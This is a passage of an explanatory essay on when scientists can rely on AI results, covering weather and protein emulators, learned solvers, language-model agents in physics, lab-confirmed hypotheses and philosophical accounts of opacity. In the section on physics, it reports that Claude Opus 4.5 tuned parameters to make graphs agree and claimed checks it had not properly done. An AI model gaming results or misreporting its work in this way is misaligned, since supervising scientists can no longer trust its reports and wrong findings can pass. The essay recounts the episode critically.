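Here Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r the distance from the storm's centre, V the wind speed around it, g the strength of gravity and f a term for the Earth's rotation. The ERA5 storms satisfy this relation. The forecasts violated it within about 200 km of the centre, and did so just as badly when the model had trained on strong storms. A model can therefore predict a storm's development reasonably well without satisfying this balance, and the violation does not explain the failure on unseen storms.

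Newer models reproduce at least one physical relation better. Storms with lower central pressure tend to have stronger winds, and Chalumeau and colleagues measured a rank correlation of −0.83 between the two in FGN's storms, against −0.88 in ECMWF's analyses. FGN learned this relation although its training scored each quantity separately. This test is looser than the wind balance because it checks the order of the storms, not the wind at a given pressure. WeatherNext Cyclones has a good record, but its developers solved the intensity problem by adding data on strong storms. Its record therefore does not overturn the result of Sun and colleagues, who studied what happens without such data.

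### The missing butterfly effect

In the logistic map, each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same few steps. In the atmosphere, each improvement adds less than the one before, because small eddies turn over faster than large weather systems and so small errors grow faster than large ones. In 1969 Edward Lorenz argued that this puts a finite limit on forecasts. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to ones twice as large, and each earlier doubling took 63% as long as the one after it. The total is 5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + … days, which never exceeds about 13.5, however small the first error. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, and put the limit at about two weeks.

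Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, found that Pangu-Weather, a learned model from Huawei, does not reproduce the effect. They extended the test to six learned models in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). They ran each model five times from starting states that differed by a thousandth of the usual uncertainty. In a physics-based simulation with a 2.5 km grid, the variance between the runs grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, starting in areas of heavy rain. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no such burst. Some of the others did, but the differences looked like evenly scattered noise and were unrelated to rain. FourCastNet's burst disappeared when Selz and Craig ran the model on a different type of processor, so the burst came from rounding in the hardware.

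The failure hardly affects everyday forecasts, because they start with errors large enough to skip the early burst of error growth, and all the models handled the later growth. It does matter to a scientist who wants to know how far ahead weather can ever be forecast, because Pangu-Weather's behaviour suggests that better measurements would extend forecasts without limit.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) that the same omission makes learned models accurate. Training data with a coarse grid and long time steps leave out the small, fast motions through which errors grow. A network can learn the average effect of those motions without inheriting the errors. They tested this with equations, also by Lorenz, that link eight slow variables to 256 fast ones. Networks trained on the slow variables at long intervals forecast well and showed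 no butterfly effect. When the same type of network was trained on all the variables at the finest time step, its errors grew rapidly, much as they do in the real system, and its forecasts were about seven times worse.

Versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps follow the same pattern. The 24-hour version gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days and has no butterfly effect, while the one-hour version shows something like a butterfly effect but is useful for only two days. This comparison is harder to interpret because the one-hour version needs 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, which gives its errors more chances to build up.

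Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to estimate past weather from later conditions. Friction and mixing destroy information about the past, so a physics-based model run in reverse soon becomes unstable. Their network gave useful estimates up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. It had learned a version of the atmosphere that was smoother and more reversible than the real one.

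Hybrid weather models keep the equations for large-scale flow and use a network only for processes too small for the grid. This corrects some of the physical errors of purely learned models. In ordinary large-scale flow, energy moves on balance from smaller to larger motions. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) found this transfer in the hybrid NeuralGCM but not in three purely learned ensembles, in forecasts from one starting date. But NeuralGCM also had too little energy at medium scales and failed to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors. The equations restore the physics they describe, but this error growth begins at scales that NeuralGCM leaves to its network.

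### Ligands in altered binding sites

Chemists face a similar question about models that predict how a drug-like molecule, or ligand, fits into a protein. AlphaFold 3 and related models take the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's formula, and output a position for every atom. They are highly accurate on known complexes. In 2025 Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether these models respond to the forces that hold the ligand in place.

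Three researchers at the University of Basel tested four models on altered versions of CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. In one test they replaced all the amino acids lining the binding site with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts that hold ATP. In another they used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings fill the pocket. A third set of changes altered the pocket's shape and chemistry. AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all still placed ATP in its usual position after the change to glycine. With phenylalanine, the predictions still tended to place ATP in the old site, and some had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The university reported that across hundreds of altered proteins, the predictions failed to reflect the changes more than half the time.

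The glycine test alone would not prove much. ATP can also bond with the protein's backbone, which glycine leaves intact, and these models must place the ligand somewhere because they have no option to predict that it does not bind. The blocked pocket is stronger evidence, since no ligand can occupy space that is already full. The most likely explanation is that the altered sequence still resembles a family of enzymes that bind ATP in one spot, and the models have learned to place it there. The orbit network similarly predicted positions without a usable law of force.

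Boltz-1x, a later version of one of these models, steers its output away from overlapping atoms. This makes the predicted structures physically possible, but the model does not calculate whether the ligand would stay in place. That may not matter for a protein close to those in the training data, but it does for a chemist who needs to predict the effect of a mutation, such as whether it will make a tumour resistant to a drug.

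### Learned equation solvers and weak baselines

Emulators of fluids and other continuous systems compete mainly on speed with numerical methods that people have refined for decades. A 2024 review by Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim found 76 articles that reported beating a standard method on an equation related to fluids. Of these, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline for the comparison.

McGreivy and Hakim set two conditions for a fair comparison. The network and the standard method must have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard method must be an efficient one for that equation. The first condition matters because a solver can run much faster if it is allowed a larger error. For a two-dimensional flow, a common type of solver has an error that shrinks with the square of the grid spacing. Making the grid ten times coarser raises the error 100-fold but cuts the work 1,000-fold, because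 there are ten times fewer points in each direction and ten times fewer time steps. If a network with a 1% error is 1,000 times faster than a solver with a 0.01% error, the solver can therefore match the network's error and speed by using the coarser grid.

The review also found signs that researchers seldom publish failures, so the literature makes the field look better than it is. Learned solvers can still be useful. Sixteen of the articles passed, and a network that takes days to train can be worthwhile for someone who needs a million similar solutions.

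Weather models are less exposed to this criticism because they are compared with the best system that a major forecasting centre can run, and anyone can check both forecasts against what happened. Before comparing their own model with GenCast, an older learned model, Alet and colleagues even corrected GenCast's weak winds so that it would perform as well as possible.

### New results in theoretical physics

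Unlike these emulators, language-model agents can derive a result and show the steps. In February 2026 Alfredo Guevara, Alexandru Lupsasca, David Skinner, Andrew Strominger and Kevin Weil of OpenAI published such a result about gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists calculate the probability of a collision from a quantity called an amplitude. Each gluon spins in one of two directions relative to its motion, called positive and negative. Physicists had argued in textbooks that, in the simplest approximation, the amplitude is zero when exactly one gluon is negative.

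The physicists had noticed that the argument fails for special alignments of the particles' momenta. They worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons and got very long expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified these, found a pattern and proposed a short formula for any number of gluons. The formula was a guess until an internal OpenAI model, after about 12 hours, arrived at the same one and proved it. The physicists checked that the formula satisfies a standard equation that builds larger amplitudes from smaller ones.

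People therefore chose the question, found the loophole and supplied the data. The AI found the general formula and its proof, which was a substantial share of the work. The result follows from the accepted theory of gluons and needs no new experiment, but it makes no direct prediction that an experiment could test, because the special alignments require complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions.

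In March 2026, Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, gave a franker account of the failures. He had supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the shape of the spray of particles from an electron–positron collision, near a point where the usual approximation breaks down. Schwartz wrote only prompts, and Claude did the algebra, programming and writing. The work took two weeks and more than 100 drafts. Schwartz estimated that it would normally take about a year.

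Claude adjusted parameters to make graphs agree instead of looking for the error, and reported checks that it had not properly done. The paper's central formula was wrong for a time because Claude had carried it over from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz caught the mistake because he knew the field. Even if the algebra that followed had been flawless, the paper would still have been wrong. A proof checker would have helped only if someone had first stated correctly what the formula was supposed to describe.

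Benchmarks give a rougher picture of how often models succeed. CritPt, which more than 50 physicists wrote in 2025, has 71 unpublished problems on the scale of a small research project, with answers that are hard to guess. GPT-5 solved about 5% of them without tools. GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 30% by March 2026, and models released since then may score higher. On OpenAI's FrontierScience test, which also covers chemistry and biology, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on olympiad-style questions in late 2025 but 25% on research tasks. Because both tests use problems that are already set up and grade only the answers, they don't measure whether a model can tell which assumptions suit a real system, which is where Claude went wrong.

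### Predictions that laboratories confirmed

Machines were testing their own hypotheses well before language models. King describes two robots he helped build. Adam looked for explanations in yeast genetics. It stored rival hypotheses as logical statements, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each. Eve searched a large set of possible drugs for the best performer, using each round of results to choose the next compounds to test. Some recent language-model systems look for explanations as Adam did, and others search for the best candidate as Eve did.

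Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, resembles Adam. Ali Ghareeb and colleagues gave it the name of a disease, dry macular degeneration, which damages the retina and is a common cause of blindness. Its agents searched the literature, proposed helping certain retinal cells to clear away debris, and ranked drugs that might do this. People carried out the experiments, and Robin analysed the data and suggested the next round. One of its suggestions, the glaucoma drug ripasudil, helped cultured cells clear more debris. This confirms a prediction about those cells, but only a clinical trial can test whether the drug helps patients.

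An experiment by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, published in February 2026, is closer to Eve. They connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to make a protein more cheaply in a mixture of cell extracts. The model designed the mixtures, robots tested more than 36,000 of them over six rounds, and staff handled reagents and improved the protocols. The cost of the protein fell by 40%, from $698 to $422 per gram. The measurement is hard to dispute, but it covers only one protein and one kind of extract. GPT-5 also did not need to know why a mixture worked, because the robots could measure whether it did.

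Laboratory confirmation is good evidence that an AI system's hypothesis is true, but poor evidence of how original it is. In 2025 Google asked its AI co-scientist, a group of agents that propose and criticise hypotheses, how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years on this question and had found the answer but not yet published it. Within two days the system's top suggestion matched theirs: the DNA picks up tails from different viruses and uses them to enter new hosts. New Scientist later pointed out that a 2023 paper by the same team, which the system had been given, already described the DNA taking viral tails. The system still had to work out the rest, but this was a much smaller step than it had first seemed. The experiments supported the hypothesis regardless of how much of it came from the earlier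 paper.

### How the world corrects emulators and agents

Emulators and agents tend to fail in different ways. An emulator's predictions depend on its training data, so they become unreliable when conditions change, as with a cyclone stronger than any in training or a binding site with its contacts removed. The output doesn't show when this has happened. If asked what happens when gravity weakens or a charge disappears, an agent that writes out a derivation can change the premise and work through the consequences. A reader can also find the premise and dispute it, as Schwartz did. But a derivation can follow correctly from a false premise, so the algebra of a gluon amplitude, for example, doesn't show that gluons exist.

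Scientists can have an agent propose a thousand candidate molecules and an emulator rank them in an afternoon. This saves a lot of laboratory time when the emulator is reliable for molecules of that kind. When it isn't, the agent will reason carefully from bad predictions, and the highest-scoring candidates will tend to be those the emulator overestimates.

Errors also come to light at different speeds. A forecasting centre can check a ten-day forecast against the weather at thousands of places within ten days, and can do this for hundreds of forecasts a year. Ginkgo's robots tested GPT-5's mixtures in a similar way. Robin's idea about the retina has passed a test in cultured cells, but a trial in patients would take years and yield one answer.

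## When a scientist can rely on an AI result

A system that has proved a famous conjecture can still get the next question wrong. A scientist who gets a single answer from such a system, or from an emulator, needs a reason to believe it. A short derivation gives that reason to anyone who follows its steps. When a method is epistemically opaque, meaning that its users cannot follow the relevant steps, they need some other reason to believe its answer.

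### Trust based on a record

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) argued that scientists can rely on an opaque simulation if it is a reliable process. Their position, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso makes another good cup likely if it came from a reliable machine, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

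Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence for reliability. Scientists can test whether a program solves its equations correctly and whether its results match measurements. They can also check whether models built in different ways agree, and how similar methods have done in the past, including the failures. The fourth source is expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider weak evidence on its own. One of their examples compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that followed individual people and one that treated large groups as uniform. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second had 5–10% more people infected, so the comparison supports the timing better than the size.

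One objection is that the tests may be opaque too. For example, a faulty random-number generator could spoil a simulation without anyone noticing. Durán and Formanek reply that scientists must also give reasons for trusting their tests, and admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends. The same gap exists outside computing, since anyone who reads a thermometer relies on whatever someone used to calibrate it.

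Scientists can also easily overrate a method's record of correct answers. If a method gets all of n independent test cases right, its error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So it takes about 300 correct answers without an error to rule out an error rate above 1%, and about 30,000 to rule out one above 0.01%. The calculation covers only cases of the kind tested, and Durán and Formanek warn against assuming that a method with a good history in one field will work in a completely different one.

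### Finding an idea and justifying it

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) thinks that a good test score alone is less than most disciplines require. But he argues that scientists often don't need to justify a network's output. He uses the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between the context of discovery, in which people come up with a claim, and the context of justification, in which they establish it. A network can suggest what to investigate, and scientists can then justify what they find by other means.

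In 2021 Alex Davies and colleagues trained a neural network to predict a knot's signature, a number that comes from its algebraic description, using measurements of the knot's geometry. The network was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It relied mostly on three of the measurements, and mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the natural slope. They conjectured a relation between slope and signature, found counterexamples, and revised it. They then proved that the slope differs from twice the signature by at most a fixed multiple of V/r³, where V and r are two further geometric measurements of the knot. The proof does not depend on the network, so the theorem holds whether or not anyone understands how the network works.

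Duede argues that the researchers did not need to look inside the network to identify the three measurements, because they only measured how much each input mattered and could have found this out by trying different combinations of inputs.

His other example is less clear-cut. Given one place that had aftershocks and one that did not, a network trained on past earthquakes ranked the first higher 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the best existing theory. Geophysicists found that three known physical quantities, including the largest change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. But in 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score using a formula with only two adjustable numbers, so the better forecasts did not require a complicated model.

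*Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity*, a 2022 conference abstract, raises a problem for exploratory research. If a network sorts unfamiliar data into groups, scientists may need a theory of the subject to interpret the groups, and that theory may be what they hoped to get from the network. They can still test their interpretation independently, as Duede recommends, but the network is then less useful as a guide.

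Duede's solution also doesn't work when the AI's output is itself the final result. Nobody verifies tomorrow's weather forecast by another method before using it, so forecasters have to rely on how accurate the model's past forecasts were.

### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Thomas Schelling's model of segregation is simple enough to run with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board ends up segregated. Anyone can follow every step, yet at first the model showed only how segregation *could* arise. Limited evidence that preferences about neighbours influence where people live came years later.

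Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, uses this case to argue that opacity is not the main obstacle to understanding the world through a model. The main obstacle is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to represent. She compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

- One recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, from photographs. Link uncertainty is low, because doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. The developers trained it mainly on white skin, so it is unreliable on other skin tones.
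- Deep Patient predicts illnesses from medical records. It did poorly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so a record of the test says little about the patient. This suggests that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, rather than the causes of disease.
- The last network guessed sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it picked out the gay man 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but many of the features it used were matters of grooming and of how people pose.

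Critics reply that not knowing how the network works does limit understanding in the stronger sense of being able to explain something. If the melanoma network relies on a visual pattern that no doctor has noticed, someone has to identify the pattern before anyone can explain why it indicates cancer. Sullivan's position allows for part of this, since she thinks scientists need to know roughly which features a model uses, but not how its weights produce each answer. *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026) treats such networks as phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without giving its cause. Kepler's third law was a reliable model of this kind.

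The evidence a scientist needs also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that higher stakes call for both stricter empirical testing and more transparency.

### Control over research

Paul Humphreys, who introduced the idea of epistemic opacity, feared that machine learning would push people away from the centre of science, because a network's internal representations may not correspond to any human concept. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, considers this too pessimistic and says that scientists have epistemic control over a method to the extent that it meets two conditions. *Tracking* means that the method responds to the standards of the field. *Tracing* means that at least one scientist can explain, in the field's own terms, how the method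 reached its result.

Whether a loss of control matters depends on the goal. Cancer biologists cannot turn a large network into an account of which molecules act on which, so it fails their standards for explanation. If they want to sort tumours into types, they don't need an explanation and can compare the network's classes with clinical and laboratory measurements. Ratti adds that people choose the data and the measure of success, and decide whether missed cases or false alarms are worse.

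This second reply is weaker. Scientists can make all those choices carefully and still get a network that recognises cancer scans by an irrelevant mark on the image. Tracing may never be complete either. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that training is sensitive to both the starting weights and the data, and that removing this sensitivity would change how networks learn. Requiring scientists to use only methods they can fully trace could therefore exclude all neural networks.

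Ratti has a different worry, that the tools influence what scientists try to do. Because networks are good at classifying tumours and poor at revealing mechanisms, biologists may drift towards classification. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, expect this to happen across science. They warn of an "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those that suit AI tools. They also warn of an "illusion of objectivity", in which scientists overlook the viewpoints a tool inherits from its developers and data.

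They also describe an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. Experiments have found that people who look up explanations online overestimate their own knowledge, and that students do the same after answering test questions with AI help. An emulator trained on the planets of one star might predict their orbital periods perfectly, but for a star four times as heavy it would give periods twice as long as the true ones. An astronomer who mistook its good predictions for an explanation might not think to ask about the star's mass.

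Messeri and Crockett concede that some of these illusions are older than AI, and that the risk is low when scientists use AI for work they could have done themselves. They argue that more capable systems will not solve the problem, because people may trust them even more. The experiments they cite support their claim about individuals, but their claim that science as a whole would narrow was a prediction. A false sense of understanding does not make a correct result wrong, but it does harm when someone extends the result to a new case.

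### Images of black holes

The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world into the equivalent of one dish the size of the Earth, but with most of its surface missing. Many different images fit its data, so astronomers made images by several methods and trusted the features that the images shared. The ring of light around the black hole in the galaxy M87 was one such feature. The positions of bright spots on the ring depended on the method, so the astronomers treated them as artefacts.

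Machine learning could speed this up, and the need is growing. The 2019 image came from observations made in 2017. Doboszewski and Elder propose conditions for trusting an opaque method here. Its training data should cover a wide range of physical possibilities, and researchers should keep track of its possible biases. They should first test it where other methods have already given answers. Elsewhere, they should trust its results only where independent methods agree.

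Scientists can come to trust a method on familiar kinds of data by checking its results, as they did in a search for asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope pictures. Volunteers found 1,488 trails, and a network trained on their work then flagged 2,487 more possible trails, of which experts confirmed 1,701. The experts did not need to know how the network recognised a trail because they could look at the picture themselves. Such checks expose false alarms but not the trails that the network missed.

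PRIMO, a machine-learning method trained on about 30,000 simulated snapshots of black holes, produced a version of the M87 image about twice as sharp as the original. Doboszewski and Elder advise against trusting the extra detail. It is finer than the telescope can resolve, so it comes from what the simulations have in common, and no independent method can check it. PRIMO's developers also published a version blurred to the telescope's real resolution.

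The simulations used to train a network can be a bigger problem than the network itself. Astronomers compared simulations of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy with 11 observed properties, and no simulation matched them all. They could not tell whether the physics, the numerical methods or one of the measurements was wrong. A network trained on these simulations would reproduce their errors, however well scientists understood the network.

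A new method can be useful even if scientists can trust it only where it agrees with an independent one. Once the two methods agree on a sample, astronomers can run the faster one on everything and check only some of its results. To check detail that no other method can reach, they need better observations.

### Four ways to check a result

What a scientist needs to know about an AI system depends on how its result can be checked. If a proof checker accepts the proof of a theorem, the system's track record is irrelevant, and the scientist only needs to answer the first of Kevin Buzzard's four questions, whether the formal statement matches the informal one.

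Recalculation is strong evidence for an AI result when the answer is easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 1,022,117 by hand is tedious, but one multiplication confirms that they are 1,009 and 1,013. Repeating a whole calculation with different software is weaker evidence. It can catch slips, but if both programs use a formula that does not apply to the system, they will give the same wrong answer.

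An experiment can test the premises behind an AI result as well as the calculation. But experiments are usually slow and expensive, so scientists have to choose which of an AI system's suggestions to test, and the system's error rate matters a great deal in that choice. An experiment's findings are also most reliable under the conditions it tested.

Some results, such as a projection of the climate in 2080, can only be checked by waiting. Until then, scientists can test the model on past periods it was not trained on, compare it with models built on different assumptions, and ask whether known physics supports the prediction. Durán and Formanek note that expert judgement matters more in climate science, where data for testing are scarce. These checks are weaker evidence than the outcome itself, so anyone who acts on the projection should also plan for the possibility that it is wrong.

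### Screening 10,000 candidates

Suppose a chemist has 10,000 candidate molecules, of which 1% are good. A model flags 90% of the good ones and 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not good | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged molecules, or 15%, are good. False alarms outnumber real finds because the original candidates included far more bad molecules than good ones. The model's overall accuracy of 95% doesn't show how useful it is, because a model that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

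If there is an easy, exact check, the false alarms hardly matter. The chemist runs it on all 585 molecules and finds the 90 good ones, although this doesn't recover the ten that the model missed. Searches for mathematical objects often work like this, because a program can test each candidate exactly.

If a laboratory test is the only check and the chemist can afford 100 tests, testing flagged molecules at random will find about 15 good ones. Without the model, 100 tests would find about one. The chemist should therefore use the list, but should not assume that any molecule on it is good before testing it.

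A second model with the same error rates could help a lot. If its mistakes were independent of the first model's, both models would select 81 good molecules and about 25 bad ones, and 100 tests would find about 77 good ones. If both had learned the same mistakes from the same data, the second would add nothing, and 100 tests would again find 15. This is why Doboszewski and Elder insist that the methods be independent.

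Now suppose the chemist moves to a different family of molecules, where 1% are still good but the model catches only 45% of them and its false-alarm rate rises to 20%. It flags 2,025 molecules, of which 45 are good, so testing 100 of those flagged would find about two good ones. The model's published error rates don't apply to this new family.

### Which limits matter

Undecidability theorems would not change any of the numbers in that example. They matter when someone promises a method that always works, but the chemist only needs useful answers about 10,000 molecules. Worst cases also matter when someone deliberately looks for them, for example by changing a few pixels to make a network misread an image. A proof that has passed a checker, or a molecule that has passed a test, is equally reliable whether or not the system understands its answer in Searle's sense.

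A shift away from the training data often does decide whether a result is usable, because both a test record and the statistical guarantees for learning assume that new cases resemble the old ones. Several signs suggest that an emulator has left its safe range:

- **The inputs are new.** A value lies outside the training range, or familiar values occur in a combination that the training data did not contain.
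- **The output stalls near the edge of what the model has seen.** Weather models trained without strong cyclones did this when a storm intensified.
- **The output ignores a change that should matter.** Models that predict protein structures kept placing a molecule in a binding site that researchers had altered or blocked.
- **The output is physically impossible.** Atoms overlap, or energy appears from nowhere. Physically plausible output can still be wrong.
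- **Retrained copies disagree.** Networks that differ only in their starting weights may give similar answers on familiar cases and diverge elsewhere. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the copies share their training data.
- **The model fails on data from another source.** One network could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy, but it failed on galaxies from a different set of simulations, as Doboszewski and Elder recount.
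- **Recent checks go worse than the record predicts.** If 15% of flagged molecules are usually good, 20 tests in a row without a success should happen less than one time in 20.

An emulator can fail without showing most of these signs, and the cyclone models still scored well on ordinary weather. Before relying on an emulator for unusual cases, a scientist can hold back the most extreme examples from its training data and test how well it predicts them. If it predicts them badly, a few new measurements or conventional simulation runs for such cases will be more useful than thousands more tests on familiar ones.
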